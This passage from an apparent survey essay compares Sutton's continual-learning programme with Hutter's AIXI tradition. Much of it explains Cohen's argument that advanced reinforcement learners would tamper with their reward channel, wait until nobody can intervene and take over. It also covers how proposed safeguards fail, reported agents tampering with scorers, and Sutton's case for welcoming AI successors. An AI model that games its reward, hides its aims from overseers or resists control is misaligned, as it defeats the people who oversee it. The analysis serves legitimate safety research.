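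AIXI fits this advice well, since it contains nothing about space, objects or people. But Hutter's theory assumes unlimited computation, whereas Sutton's argument is about computation that is growing but still scarce.

In the 2026 interview, Sutton called large language models both a positive and a negative example of the lesson. They absorbed the internet and kept improving with more computing power, but he expects the finite supply of human text to limit them. He rejected synthetic data as a solution because people have to write the program that generates it, and that program's world will be small. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, objected that some self-driving car companies train mostly in simulation and do well. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, replied that engineers keep repairing those simulators whenever a car fails on a real road, and that an agent should build and repair its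 own. He thus concedes that simulation works if enough engineers maintain it, so his objection is mainly to the labor this takes.

### A world too big to learn

Javed presented the big world hypothesis in Edmonton in March 2023 and published it with Sutton the following year. According to the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute's summary of his talk (Amii, 2023), the world in many problems is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent cannot represent the best policy. Even a camera with 10 by 10 black-or-white pixels can produce about $10^{30}$ different pictures, a billion billion times the number of adjustable weights in a trillion-weight network.

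A large world can have a short description and still be too large for an agent inside it to simulate in full. The rules of the Game of Life fit into a few lines, so AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's prior, gives a world that follows them a high probability. But predicting what a large grid will look like after a thousand steps generally requires computing those steps, and an agent made of a few of the grid's cells can't do that for the whole grid.

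Sutton considers the hypothesis obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed adds that the two largest AI systems in the world could not model each other, since each is as complex as the other. AIXI has similar difficulty modeling a second AIXI. Faster computers may not help, either. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites one of Javed and Sutton's reasons, that more computing power also lets an agent sense the world in finer detail. It contrasts their view with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues, under which an agent trained in enough simulated worlds may learn the process that generates reality and need no further training for the real world.

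An agent too small for its world can't reach the optimum, but that doesn't mean it should never stop learning. For example, a robot might have room in its memory for only one number, its forecast of the day's dust, and work in two flats, one with 1 load of dust a day and the other with 5.

| How often the robot changes flats | Average error, fixed forecast of 3 | Average error, learning with step size 0.5 |
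|---|---|---|
| Every 100 days | 2 | 0.08 |
| Every day | 2 | 2.67 |

If the robot stays for 100 days, its error starts at 4 and halves every day, so learning is far better than any fixed forecast. If it moves every day, learning only shifts its forecast toward the value for the flat it has just left. If it could store two numbers and tell the flats apart, it could keep one number for each flat and never learn again. Continual learning therefore helps if the agent is too small to remember everything and stays in one part of the world long enough to adapt to it. Sutton assumes both conditions when he says that people need an approximation tuned to the part of the world they are in.

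Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024), in *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, also describe a small agent that cannot store all the information its world offers and must choose what to keep. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, a joint paper from Alberta and IDSIA, tried to make the hypothesis exact. They placed the agent inside a world that can run any program, so the world stays bigger however much the agent grows, whereas others had put explicit limits on an agent's memory or computation. They contrasted their agent with the unconstrained AIXI and observed that Orseau and Ring's work on embedded agents had not dealt with learning under limited capacity.

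Their agent pursues "interactivity", meaning behaviour that becomes more complex while remaining predictable from its past experience. In practice, they measure how much smaller the agent's prediction errors are than those of a copy that has stopped learning. Any agent that stops learning is suboptimal by this standard, but that is almost true by definition and doesn't show that a robot rewarded for collecting dust should keep learning forever. In their experiments, ordinary deep networks, which are nonlinear, had trouble sustaining interactivity, while deep linear networks did better as they grew.

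### Forgetting, and losing the ability to learn

An agent that must keep learning can easily destroy what it already knows. Suppose the robot predicts how many loads of dust a room holds by adding two weights: 3 for the carpet, learned over years, and 1 for this week's guests. It expects 4 loads and finds 2. It can correct both weights equally or give each its own step size. Either way, its next prediction for the same room is 3.

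| | Step sizes (carpet, guests) | New carpet weight | New guest weight | Prediction once the guests leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared step size | 0.25, 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Separate step sizes | 0.01, 0.49 | 2.98 | 0.02 | 2.98 |

If the carpet still collects 3 loads, the robot with the shared step size has unlearned something true because of one odd day. In a large network, a single example can damage much of what the network learned earlier. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Javed says that companies avoid it by collecting data from many users and updating the model in one batch, but that doesn't help someone who wants to teach their own copy something specific. Sutton's solution is for the network to learn a separate step size for each weight, so that most weights hardly change.

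A network can also lose its ability to learn. It starts with random weights, and Sutton explains that training uses up the variety they provide. His group's algorithm, continual backprop, keeps adding new units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which are useful. He calls forgetting "totally curable", but says that combining these methods well is still work for the next couple of years.

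AIXI has neither problem, because it keeps its whole history and has no network that could lose its ability to learn. Someone who studies only ideal agents would have no reason to investigate either problem, but people who build learning robots face both routinely.

### The Alberta Plan and OaK

*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) turned these ideas into a research programme for the following five to ten years. It defines the problem of AI as maximising reward through continual sensing and acting, with limited computation and possibly among other agents. The agent has no separate training phase, and any learning or planning it does happens at every step. It may have to act before it finishes computing, because a better decision could come too late to be useful.

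The plan has twelve steps. The first six cover learning from experience without a model of the world, beginning with the step sizes in the example above. The next three add planning, including a first prototype that predicts one time step ahead. The tenth and eleventh give the agent higher-level concepts. In the last, a machine increases the intelligence of a partner, either a person or another machine.

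In 2025 Sutton gave talks on the eleventh step, Oak, under the name OaK. According to NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the agent creates its own abstractions in five stages. Suppose the cleaning robot has constructed a feature that is high when it stands by the door with an empty bin. It sets itself the subtask of reaching that state. It then learns an option, a way of behaving with a rule for when to stop. Next it learns a model of the option, which predicts where the robot will end up and how much reward it will collect on the way. Finally, it plans with that model, so it can treat "go to the door with an empty bin" as one move instead of hundreds of wheel turns. In the 2022 plan, the subtask keeps the ordinary rewards and adds a bonus for finishing with the feature high, so the robot still has a reason to pick up dust on its way. If a model never proves useful in planning, the agent discards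 it along with its subtask and tries another.

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, video-game programmer John Carmack's start-up, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton's new venture is a bet against today's AI models* reports that they want an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans in real time on 20 watts, without storing or replaying data. Javed admits that the memory alone would probably use more than 20 watts with present technology. Sutton estimates that computing will become a hundred times more efficient in five to ten years, which would cut a design's power use from 2,000 watts to 20. He assumes that efficiency doubles every 18 months, which would give a factor of about 100 in ten years but only about 10 in five.

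### What the plans leave out

The Alberta Plan devotes one sentence to danger. Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski concede that every powerful technology "contains the potential for abuse" but say they are convinced that more far-sighted and complex intelligence will "overall be good for the world". The plan doesn't discuss alignment or agents that interfere with their own reward, and the abstract of the OaK talk doesn't mention safety. In the 2026 interview, Alfred Lin, one of the hosts, asked whether humans would become irrelevant if everything went right with Oak. "I don't think that's true at all," Sutton replied, and predicted a more exciting world for them. He and Javed also said they wanted Oak Lab's staff to be "super aligned", meaning in agreement with one another.

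We can't tell from this silence whether they consider alignment unimportant, premature or somebody else's job. But the plan's description of its agents raises the problem, because they learn to "predict and control their sensory input signals", above all the reward. If we take that literally, a robot that sets off its own dust sensor has succeeded. Lewandowski and colleagues consider an idealised agent that controls its entire experience by reading and writing its own inputs, as if it had a delusion box.

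Such failures can occur even in an agent far too limited to understand its world. The programs that used the bucket in the tomato-watering test were small learners of the kind Alberta studies, and the shortcut was easier for them to find than watering the tomatoes. The big world hypothesis makes these failures look remote, because if no agent comes near the optimum, there is little point in asking what an optimal one would do, and a small agent might never find out how to take over its reward. But the hypothesis also weakens some reassuring results, such as Orseau and Armstrong's proofs for simple learners. These require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, which is impossible in a world too big to visit in full.

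The plan conflicts more directly with alignment research over human help. It gives low priority to special training sets and human assistance because they don't scale with computing power. This advice has a good record for improving ability. A chess program can discover better openings than people could teach it, because the rules decide who has won. But no such rules determine whether the owner of a flat would rather have clean floors or an undisturbed nap. That goal can come only from human judgement, so a machine has to get it from people however much computing power it has. Someone could accept everything in "The Bitter Lesson" and still think that Christiano and Leike were right to pay people to compare clips.

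Continual learning creates a further difficulty. *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025), a keynote at a conference on lifelong learning agents, warned that many methods of evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that stays the same. For example, an inspector who approves an OaK robot in March knows little about the subtasks it will have invented by June. Researchers can therefore work on safety within Alberta's programme without appealing to ideal agents.

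### People who worked in both schools

The two schools have shared researchers and methods. Joel Veness worked with Hutter on MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI that learned a simple version of Pac-Man, and then moved to Alberta. David Silver, Sutton's student, also worked on it. MC-AIXI replaces AIXI's sum over all programs with a mixture of small predictors that use only recent history, and replaces complete look-ahead with a random sample of possible futures. The sampling method extended an algorithm by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári, and Szepesvári became a professor at Alberta.

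At Alberta, Veness helped Marc Bellemare, Yavar Naddaf and Michael Bowling build the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets the same program play dozens of Atari games. It resembles the Legg-Hutter measure but uses a set of real games instead of all computable environments. DeepMind then used Atari games to test DQN, and Veness, Bellemare, Silver and Legg all co-wrote the DQN paper. This work made agents more capable but was not alignment research. Mark Ring also worked both in Hutter's circle and at Alberta.

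For several years, DeepMind employed members of both schools. Taproot Edmonton's *Alberta AI pioneer plans new research institute in Edmonton* (2023) reports that Sutton, Bowling and Patrick Pilarski founded the company's Alberta office in 2017 and that the office had recently closed. Leike, Everitt and Orseau did safety research for DeepMind during that period, so their employer alone can't explain the difference between the schools.

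Sutton's views on succession are his own. Bowling and Pilarski put their names to the plan's sentence about abuse and benefit, so they were on record in 2022 as expecting more intelligence to be good for the world. That is a much weaker claim than Sutton's case for accepting replacement by machines, and a full-time alignment researcher could agree with it. Martha White and Adam White co-wrote the *Forager* paper (Tang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), which presents a testbed for agents that never stop learning in a big, partially observable world. Their interest in such agents doesn't commit them to any view about whether machines should replace people.

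## Do ideal agents tell us about real ones?

The Alberta school studies agents that will never come close to optimal behaviour, while Hutter's students have mostly asked what an optimal agent would do. Their most alarming answer is in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), by Michael Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, with Hutter and Michael Osborne. The paper argues that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably seize control of its own reward, and that people would not survive this. Ring and Orseau had assumed that their agents already knew enough about the delusion box to use it, but Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argue that an advanced agent would look for such a shortcut by itself.

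### A box, a camera and a sheet of paper

The argument starts from the assumption that a hard practical problem, how to judge whether the world is in a good state, has been solved. In Cohen and Hutter's summary for The Decoder, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly measures how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent receives the number in the picture as its reward.

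The agent has to work out where its reward comes from, and two hypotheses fit everything it has seen. The reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera reads. In *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen calls these the distal and the proximal model, because the camera is closer to the agent than the box is. The agent can test them by holding a sheet of paper with a different number in front of the camera. It then receives the number on the paper as its reward, so it drops the distal model.

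From then on the agent tries to keep a 1 in front of the camera for ever. Asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to reduce the risk a little further. It has no reason to stop at a risk of one in a million, because one in ten million is better, so it would compete with people for every bit of usable energy on Earth.

Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" for this behaviour because it suggests that more careful designers could have avoided it. In his example, the designers specify the goal perfectly, but the agent interferes with the equipment that carries the score. Any reward has to reach the agent through equipment of some kind.

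Suppose a camera on the ceiling scores the cleaning robot from 0 to 1 in every cycle, depending on how clean the floor looks. The robot has $H$ cycles left and can earn $c$ per cycle by sweeping. It gives a probability of $p$ to the idea that its reward depends on the picture rather than the floor. To test this, it spends one cycle putting a photograph of a spotless floor over the lens. If the idea is right, it gets 1 in that cycle and in all later ones. If the idea is wrong, it gets 0 once and goes back to sweeping. The test is worthwhile if

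$$pH+(1-p)(H-1)c>Hc,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{c}{H(1-c)+c}.$$

With $c=0.9$, the robot needs the following probabilities.

| Cycles left | Probability above which the robot should test |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 0.009 |

A robot with a thousand cycles left should run the test even if it is 99% sure that the photograph won't work. The longer it expects to benefit from the answer, the smaller the loss from testing is relative to the possible gain.

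The calculation leaves out the owner, who would take the photograph down and might switch the robot off. Like the robot that waited until it was safe to hack its reward, a robot that plans far ahead would keep its test brief and leave the photograph up only once nobody could remove it. The argument therefore ends with the agent taking over the world rather than simply cleaning the flat badly.

### Six assumptions

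In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen goes through the six assumptions behind the argument and asks how likely each is to fail.

| | Assumption | For the robot | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An advanced agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person | It considers both the floor and the picture as the source of its reward | Tasks too narrow to need such reasoning |
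| 2 | It weighs the costs and benefits of learning rationally | It runs a test that is worth more than it costs | Agents built to be pessimistic |
| 3 | It has no strong built-in bias against the proximal model | It doesn't dismiss the picture as far-fetched | A program that knows only chess |
| 4 | Testing costs little | Holding up a photograph takes a moment | Agents that care only about the next few rewards |
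| 5 | If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with enough possible actions can probably manage it | There is some way to keep people from the camera | An agent in a sealed room |
| 6 | An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in a game that it is possible to win | It outwits its owner | Agents not much more capable than people |

The assumption about bias can fail for a chess program. "I get reward for winning" is a much simpler hypothesis than "I am on a planet with a computer that simulates chess and stores the result in a memory cell", so the program might never give the second one much weight. But a robot that works among cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity. Cohen also expects developers to start many agents with ready-made models of the world.

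One of Cohen's interviewers suggested training the bias in: the owner could hold up the paper several times, press a button and tell the agent that these rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then believe that reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody presses the button. This belief is slightly more complicated but still proximal. He thought that with enough such complications the agent might ignore the proximal model, and he wanted somebody to investigate.

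The fifth assumption is the weakest. The lack of a proof that a lock is unbreakable is a poor reason to believe that somebody will break it, even though an engineer who claims the lock is unbreakable should have to prove it. Cohen needs the stronger claim, that somebody will break the lock, to get from "the agent would take over if it could" to "it would take over".

Cohen wrote the essay for a prize competition and estimated the probability of each way people might survive. He gave a 20% chance that governments successfully ban dangerous agents, and 15% and 13% to two ways a smaller group might stop them without general agreement. He gave a 3% chance that almost nobody builds such agents carelessly, and a 10% chance that at least one assumption fails in every dangerous agent. The total is 61%, which leaves a 39% chance of catastrophe. He meant the figures to be optimistic, and adding them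 assumes that the ways to survive never overlap. If they were independent, the chance of survival would be only about 48%.

Peer reviewers had accepted the conditional argument, but these percentages are Cohen's personal estimates. A reader who thinks real agents will usually violate one of the assumptions can accept the argument and still consider the danger small.

Cohen also argues that several popular safeguards would fail against such an agent. Even an agent that plans as if nobody could press its off switch might start a second program to guard its reward, which would keep running after the owner switched off the agent. He makes a related objection to recursive reward modelling, in which agents help people to check stronger agents. If the helpers are also reward maximisers, the strongest agent can offer them all maximum reward for ever, and they have no reason to refuse.

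### A sealed room

Each of Cohen's own proposals gives up one of the assumptions. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) describes a "boxed myopic artificial intelligence", or BoMAI, which runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The agent prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door opens, and all remaining rewards are 0. BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's rewards, so it gains nothing from influencing the outside world.

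To learn, BoMAI sometimes lets a human mentor choose its actions for a whole episode. The probability of this is

$$p_{\text{exp}}=\min\{1,\ \eta\,\mathrm{IG}\}$$

where $\mathrm{IG}$ is the information BoMAI expects to gain from watching the mentor, and $\eta$ is a constant. In each episode, it gains on average at least $p_{\text{exp}}\times\mathrm{IG}$, which is at least $p_{\text{exp}}^2/\eta$. But BoMAI starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can gain only a finite amount of information. The squares of all the probabilities therefore have a finite expected total. If that total is 100, BoMAI can expect at most 10,000 episodes in which the chance of calling the mentor is 10% or more.

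Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and they expect it to do far better. The proof requires the true world to be among BoMAI's hypotheses, which means BoMAI has to consider so many that no real computer could run it. The claim that BoMAI is unambitious also holds only in the limit.

The design also has practical drawbacks. The agent can help the world only through what the operator understands and carries out of the room. It may also flatter or manipulate the operator to get a better score. In the interview, Cohen called this bad but not disastrous, since the damage would be "limited to the brain of the operator". Developers would have to give up agents that act directly in the world, such as cleaning robots.

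A short horizon is less secure without a room, because an agent that cares only about the next hour has a reason to break the clock that ends the hour if it can. Cohen said that designers should then ask how long it takes to break the clock, not how long it takes to take over the world. An agent with a short horizon can still learn from all its past episodes while caring only about the present one.

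### An agent that expects the worst

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, kept the long horizon and changed the way the agent handles uncertainty. Their agent collects the most plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the model in which it turns out worst:

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in M}\ V^{\pi}_{\nu}$$

Here $M$ is the set of plausible models and $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the reward that plan $\pi$ would earn in model $\nu$. Suppose sweeping earns the robot 0.9 in every model. Covering the lens earns 1 in one model, 0 in a second because only the floor counts, and 0 in a third because the owner removes the robot's battery. The worst case is 0.9 for sweeping and 0 for covering the lens, so the robot sweeps. It might do so even if it considered the first model by far the most likely, as long as the others were plausible enough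 to stay in the set.

If every option looks bad, the agent asks a mentor to act for it. As it watches, it discards models in which the mentor's ordinary actions lead to disaster, so it becomes able to act by itself. Cohen and Hutter proved that it eventually does at least as well as its mentor. They also proved that designers can make the agent pessimistic enough to avoid causing any unprecedented event of a given complexity, with a probability as high as they like. The designers don't have to define which events are bad.

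This is a strong guarantee, because human extinction is unprecedented. It doesn't cover harm with a precedent, so an owner who once covered the lens to test the camera may have weakened the guarantee. The agent is also impractical unless its set of models is very simple. On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen described RAMBO, a method by Marc Rigter and colleagues, as a practical relative. It trains one neural network to choose actions that earn a high reward, and another to model the world so that those actions earn little, while still fitting the data. Cohen thought it plausible that a much larger version could be safe and superhuman.

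### Staying close to a trusted policy

AI companies have used a simpler safeguard in training language models. They start with a network that predicts human text, then train it for reward while penalising it for moving too far from the original. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), Cohen and Hutter, with Stuart Russell and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio, showed that this penalty becomes unreliable for an advanced agent if the policy it must stay close to is itself a prediction of what a person would do.

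The agent maximises its expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{reward}]-\beta\sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ is the trusted policy and $\beta$ is the weight on the penalty. If the agent is certain to take an action that the trusted policy takes with probability $q$, the sum is $\ln(1/q)$. A careful human cleaner would never cover the lens, so if the trusted policy were a perfect copy of the cleaner, $q$ would be 0 and the penalty infinite. But a good predictor that has learned from a limited number of examples can't rule the action out.

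If the predictor assigns covering the lens a probability of one in a million, the penalty with $\beta=1$ is 13.8 units of reward. Covering the lens raises the robot's reward from 0.9 to 1 per cycle, a gain of 100 over 1,000 cycles. If the robot then stands still, the penalty grows little, because the predictor rates standing still as normal for a cleaner. The penalty grows with the logarithm of the improbability, so even a probability of one in a trillion would raise it to only 27.6. The probability would have to be below about 1 in $10^{43}$ to deter the robot. A larger $\beta$ would help, but it would also discourage useful improvements on the human cleaner.

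Cohen and colleagues also trained a language model with reinforcement learning and found evidence that the problem plausibly matters in practice, though they acknowledged that the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the exact failure the theory describes. They proposed replacing the rule "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". In his earlier interview, Cohen had described a similar imitator, which gives probability only to actions it is confident a person would take and requests another demonstration when it is uncertain. Covering the lens would then have a probability of exactly 0. The alternative is theoretical so far, and a robot working among unfamiliar objects might need to request demonstrations very often.

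### Does a trained network aim at its reward?

All this assumes that the agent is trying to get reward. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in the post *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a network in training without becoming its aim. A host of Hear This Idea illustrated the view with dogs. Somebody who repeatedly breeds from the puppy that is best at a trick will eventually get dogs that do the trick, though none of them has ever worked for a treat. Likewise, training might give the cleaning robot a habit of moving towards dust, in which case it would have no reason to use a photograph of a clean floor to get reward.

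Cohen replied with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, each only 50 times. In the first few rounds of a game, it has to find out what raises the score. An agent that does this well treats the score as evidence about what it should do. Cohen thinks the important point is that the agent gets this evidence through a physical channel it can interfere with, whether or not we call its behavior "wanting reward".

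Cohen is right about agents that have to learn new tasks from their rewards as they go along. But a company can train a network, stop updating it and put it to work without any reward. His example doesn't show that such a network will look for a reward signal it no longer receives. Cohen expects such networks to be of limited use in some settings, and he expects few developers to give up continual learning without a good reason. The dispute therefore depends partly on how people build and use future systems. Cohen's argument fits an agent of the kind the Alberta Plan describes, which learns from rewards throughout its life, better than it fits a network whose training has ended.

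Some of Cohen's opponents also point out that the brain learns from reward, yet most people don't devote their lives to getting as much dopamine as possible. Cohen replies that people aren't pure reinforcement learners, because they have innate desires, such as sexual attraction, that no reward had to teach them. This weakens the comparison, but it doesn't show that a trained network will aim at reward. Language models don't start reinforcement learning from nothing either, since they have already learned to predict text.

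Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet few people try to have as many as they can. Cohen told interviewers that evolution is a slow and crude optimiser that hasn't had time to react to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world could test a policy in imagined situations before they occur. His answer explains why a better optimiser might produce purer reward seekers, but it implies that a poor one can produce capable agents that want something else.

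Wyeth (2026), in *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, takes Turner's objection seriously but thinks it will matter less over time. He expects companies to give their systems longer tasks and let them keep learning as they work, so rewards will arrive many times during a task. The systems could also learn from seeing their rewards directly, which would make them look more like AIXI.

Wyeth describes three ways such a system might still stop pursuing reward as it became superintelligent. After deployment, rewards might no longer change the network as they did in training. The system might come to see itself and its rewards as ordinary parts of the physical world and lose interest in them. Or it might have cared all along about something else that coincided with reward only until circumstances changed.

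After discussions with Cohen, Wyeth worries less about the last two. Training has rewarded the system across many tasks and several changes of circumstances. He asks why a new year or a new president would change its goals without also damaging its abilities. But a system can keep its skills in a new situation and still pursue the wrong goal. A video-game agent that has always found the star on the right may run to the right just as skilfully after somebody moves the star. Cohen replies that a rational agent would correct itself after one failed attempt, but it can do so only if it still receives the reward.

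One reader objected that the theory of AIXI leaves out inner alignment, the question of whether training gives a system the goal its designers chose, because it assumes a goal. Wyeth answered that AIXI still has to learn where its rewards come from. With a bad prior, it could hold on to a false belief about this and behave much like a system with the wrong goal. He admitted he was still confused about the issue, and that some of these failures might be dangerous even if the system didn't pursue reward.

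### Is the trouble with reward, or with AIXI?

Ben Goertzel, who had employed Legg at Webmind, accepts that reward maximisers could be dangerous but denies that we can conclude much from this about AI in general. In *Superintelligence*, Goertzel (2015) reviews the work of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He thinks they mistake a problem with one approach for a problem with all AI, and often present a merely possible disaster as likely. He prefers the "open-ended intelligence" of David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, who see intelligence as a self-organising process that develops together with its surroundings and has no fixed reward to maximise.

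The complaint about possible and likely disasters is fair, and Cohen's fifth assumption is open to it. But giving up reward doesn't remove the problem if the agent still learns its goal from evidence. Cohen considers an agent that infers people's goals by watching them. It could conclude that they want a clean floor, or that their actions serve to produce recordings of human behaviour in its memory. The second reading would give it a reason to take control of the recordings. He grants that an agent may find this reading less plausible than the proximal model of reward. Goertzel's alternative avoids a fixed goal, but then nobody can predict what the system will do with people.

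In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more broadly that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems work with goals that are slightly wrong. They argue that if a system is capable enough and its goal is a fixed outcome, pursuing that goal tends to end in catastrophe. Van Roy also co-authored the paper on big world simulators, which studies agents too small for their world. A warning like Cohen's can therefore come from the study of limited agents.

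In 2026 critics of AIXI Labs, a new organisation that studies safety through variants of AIXI, made a different objection. One of them argued that people give rewards to signal what they want, while AIXI is designed to maximise reward as a number and ignore the signal. The critic found it unsurprising that such an agent tampers with its reward, since the problem it solves doesn't require the number to mean anything. Useful systems have to respond to the signal, the critic argued, or nobody would build them. People also know that their senses can deceive them, yet they still learn what others want. The critic thought that companies already handle the problem fairly well by training networks on human text and then rewarding them in short episodes through a fairly secure channel.

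This objection explains well why present systems don't behave like AIXI, but it is less convincing about future ones, because commercial pressure can remove only the failures that customers notice. Until it covers the lens, a robot that is waiting for a safe chance to do so looks the same as one that sweeps because its owner wants a clean floor. The critic accepted that short episodes may not last but thought that any replacement would have to carry the signal as well.

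Other critics, including Demski and Garrabrant, object to AIXI as a model because it is separate from its environment and can't be computed. These are serious problems for predicting what an agent does about its own program. They matter less to Cohen's argument, because the camera, the lens and the photograph are outside the agent. Even an agent that can't model someone rewriting its code can predict what happens if it covers the lens.

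Wyeth thinks the objection has also become less urgent. AI systems have so far improved themselves mostly by speeding up software engineering, and much less by rewriting their own code as early theorists imagined. He finds AIXI useful because it describes a system at a level engineers can work with, as a largely opaque predictor combined with a planner that uses its predictions. Networks trained on text resemble the predictor, and people can read their probabilities directly. But reinforcement learning then trains the behaviour directly, without a separate planner to inspect, so he concedes that the theory may exaggerate how much access people have. He also says that his career gives him a reason to think well of AIXI, and that theorems about it can at best hold for real systems in the limit.

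These concessions weaken Cohen's remedies the most. The pessimistic agent needs a set of models and a planner that compares them, and a trained network may contain neither in a form its designers can access. The warning requires less, because a system can exploit its camera even if nobody can find the part of the network that does so.

### The robot with a small memory

An agent in the Alberta school's big world never has a complete list of hypotheses about its reward. Suppose the cleaning robot learns by Q-learning and, on one move in ten, picks at random among four possible actions. It doesn't form a theory about the camera. If covering the lens takes a sequence of ten particular moves, the chance of making all of them by random exploration is $0.025^{10}$, or about 1 in $10^{16}$, so the robot will almost certainly wear out before that happens.

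The robot can, however, find a shorter route. If it parks directly under the camera, its white lid fills the picture and the score rises to 1. Discovering this takes only one unusual move from the neighbouring spot, so it happens after about 40 visits to that spot on average. The robot's learning rule then raises the value of parking under the camera, and the floor gets dirty. When the owner comes home, sees the dust and moves the camera, the robot does nothing to prevent it.

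Sutton's OaK design makes longer routes easier to find by turning sequences of moves into single options. If the robot has already learned to fetch flat objects and to reach up to the ceiling, covering the lens may take two choices instead of ten. With the same exploration, the chance is $0.025^2$, or 1 in 1,600. A robot with models of both options could find the combination by planning, without trying it at random.

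| Robot | How it finds the shortcut | What it does about its owner |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal agent | Compares two hypotheses and tests them | Waits until nobody can stop it |
| Small learner | Stumbles on it, if it takes very few moves | Nothing |
| Small learner with options and a model | Combines skills it already has | Depends on how far ahead it plans |

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) questions two assumptions behind the ideal view, that learning is the search for a solution rather than adaptation, and that every goal is the maximisation of a reward. If learning never ends, we can't predict a robot's behaviour from what it would do after finding the best policy. But a robot that keeps adapting may adapt to the camera as well as to the dust. An agent's limits make it less likely to find a particular shortcut and less able to defend it, but they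 don't make it prefer a clean floor to a picture of one.

### Systems that cheat

Real systems do exploit the gap between a score and what people want. The boat in the racing game and the bucket in the tomato world were early examples. In 2025 and 2026, METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, reported on agents that tampered with scoring programs or tried to find out how a scorer worked instead of simply doing their task. Marklund and colleagues say most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign and designers could typically fix it by changing the goal. They expect this to stop being true as systems become more capable.

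A system that tampers with a test doesn't necessarily have reward as its goal. If training rewarded it for making tests pass, it may have learned to do that by any available means, which is compatible with Turner's view. An agent that investigates an unfamiliar scorer is closer to what Cohen predicts, because it behaves as if it were trying to find out where its score comes from. But it might only be applying a habit that worked in training.

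Open cheating also differs from the final stage of Cohen's argument. When an interviewer asked whether somewhat less advanced agents would cause similar but smaller disasters, Cohen doubted it. He argued that people switch off an agent that visibly misbehaves, so cheating would be a poor way to collect reward over a long life. An agent that cheats where people can catch it either doesn't look that far ahead or has nothing to lose after the current task. Most agents that people have caught are therefore more like the robot parked under the camera than the one that waits.

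Such evidence supports the first half of the argument, that capable systems find unintended ways to raise their scores. It can't settle the second half, because nobody would report a system that hid its intentions well. If a system cheats less after researchers make cheating easier to detect, they still have to find out whether it has changed its aim or only become more careful. They could give it tasks where it has good reason to believe that nobody is checking, much as the absent-supervisor gridworld does, but a more capable system would also be better at recognising such a test.

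## Sutton's case for succession, and the answers to it

Michael Cohen wants to stop advanced agents from taking power away from people. Richard Sutton also expects the most intelligent agents to end up with the power, but he thinks people should welcome them. He argues that succession is inevitable, that it is good, and that control based on fear does harm. The first claim is a forecast and the other two are value judgements, and someone can accept any one of the three and reject the others.

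### From Toronto to Los Angeles

In 2023 Sutton spoke alongside Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google at a Schwartz Reisman Institute conference in Toronto. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who should have the authority to choose goals for machines. He suggested that people might treat some AIs as citizens rather than tools, though not systems such as self-driving cars. He thought it would be unethical to keep powerful AIs as slaves, and that people should not resist AIs that may become their "successors". The newsletter Turing Post quotes him as saying, apparently in the same year, that enhanced humans and then AIs would succeed us and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

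Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton in *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*, an episode of his podcast The Trajectory released in August 2024. The episode is part of a series about what would make a worthy successor to humanity.

Sutton spoke about the subject much more often after he and Andrew Barto won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, in March 2025. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he called people who predict an AI catastrophe "out of line" and their concerns "overblown". His talk at that year's Upper Bound conference in Edmonton, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Sutton, 2025), presented human-like machine intelligence as inevitable. In Singapore in June, he called the result of AI development an "unalloyed good", according to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025). The Shanghai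 government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) reports that he said in Shanghai in September that some organisations and people stoke fear of AI because they benefit from it.

Sutton repeated the main points at UCLA in February 2026. Later that year, after denying that people would become irrelevant if his Oak project succeeded, he told Sequoia Capital that he expected many separate minds built to the same design.

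### Four steps, and how sure they are

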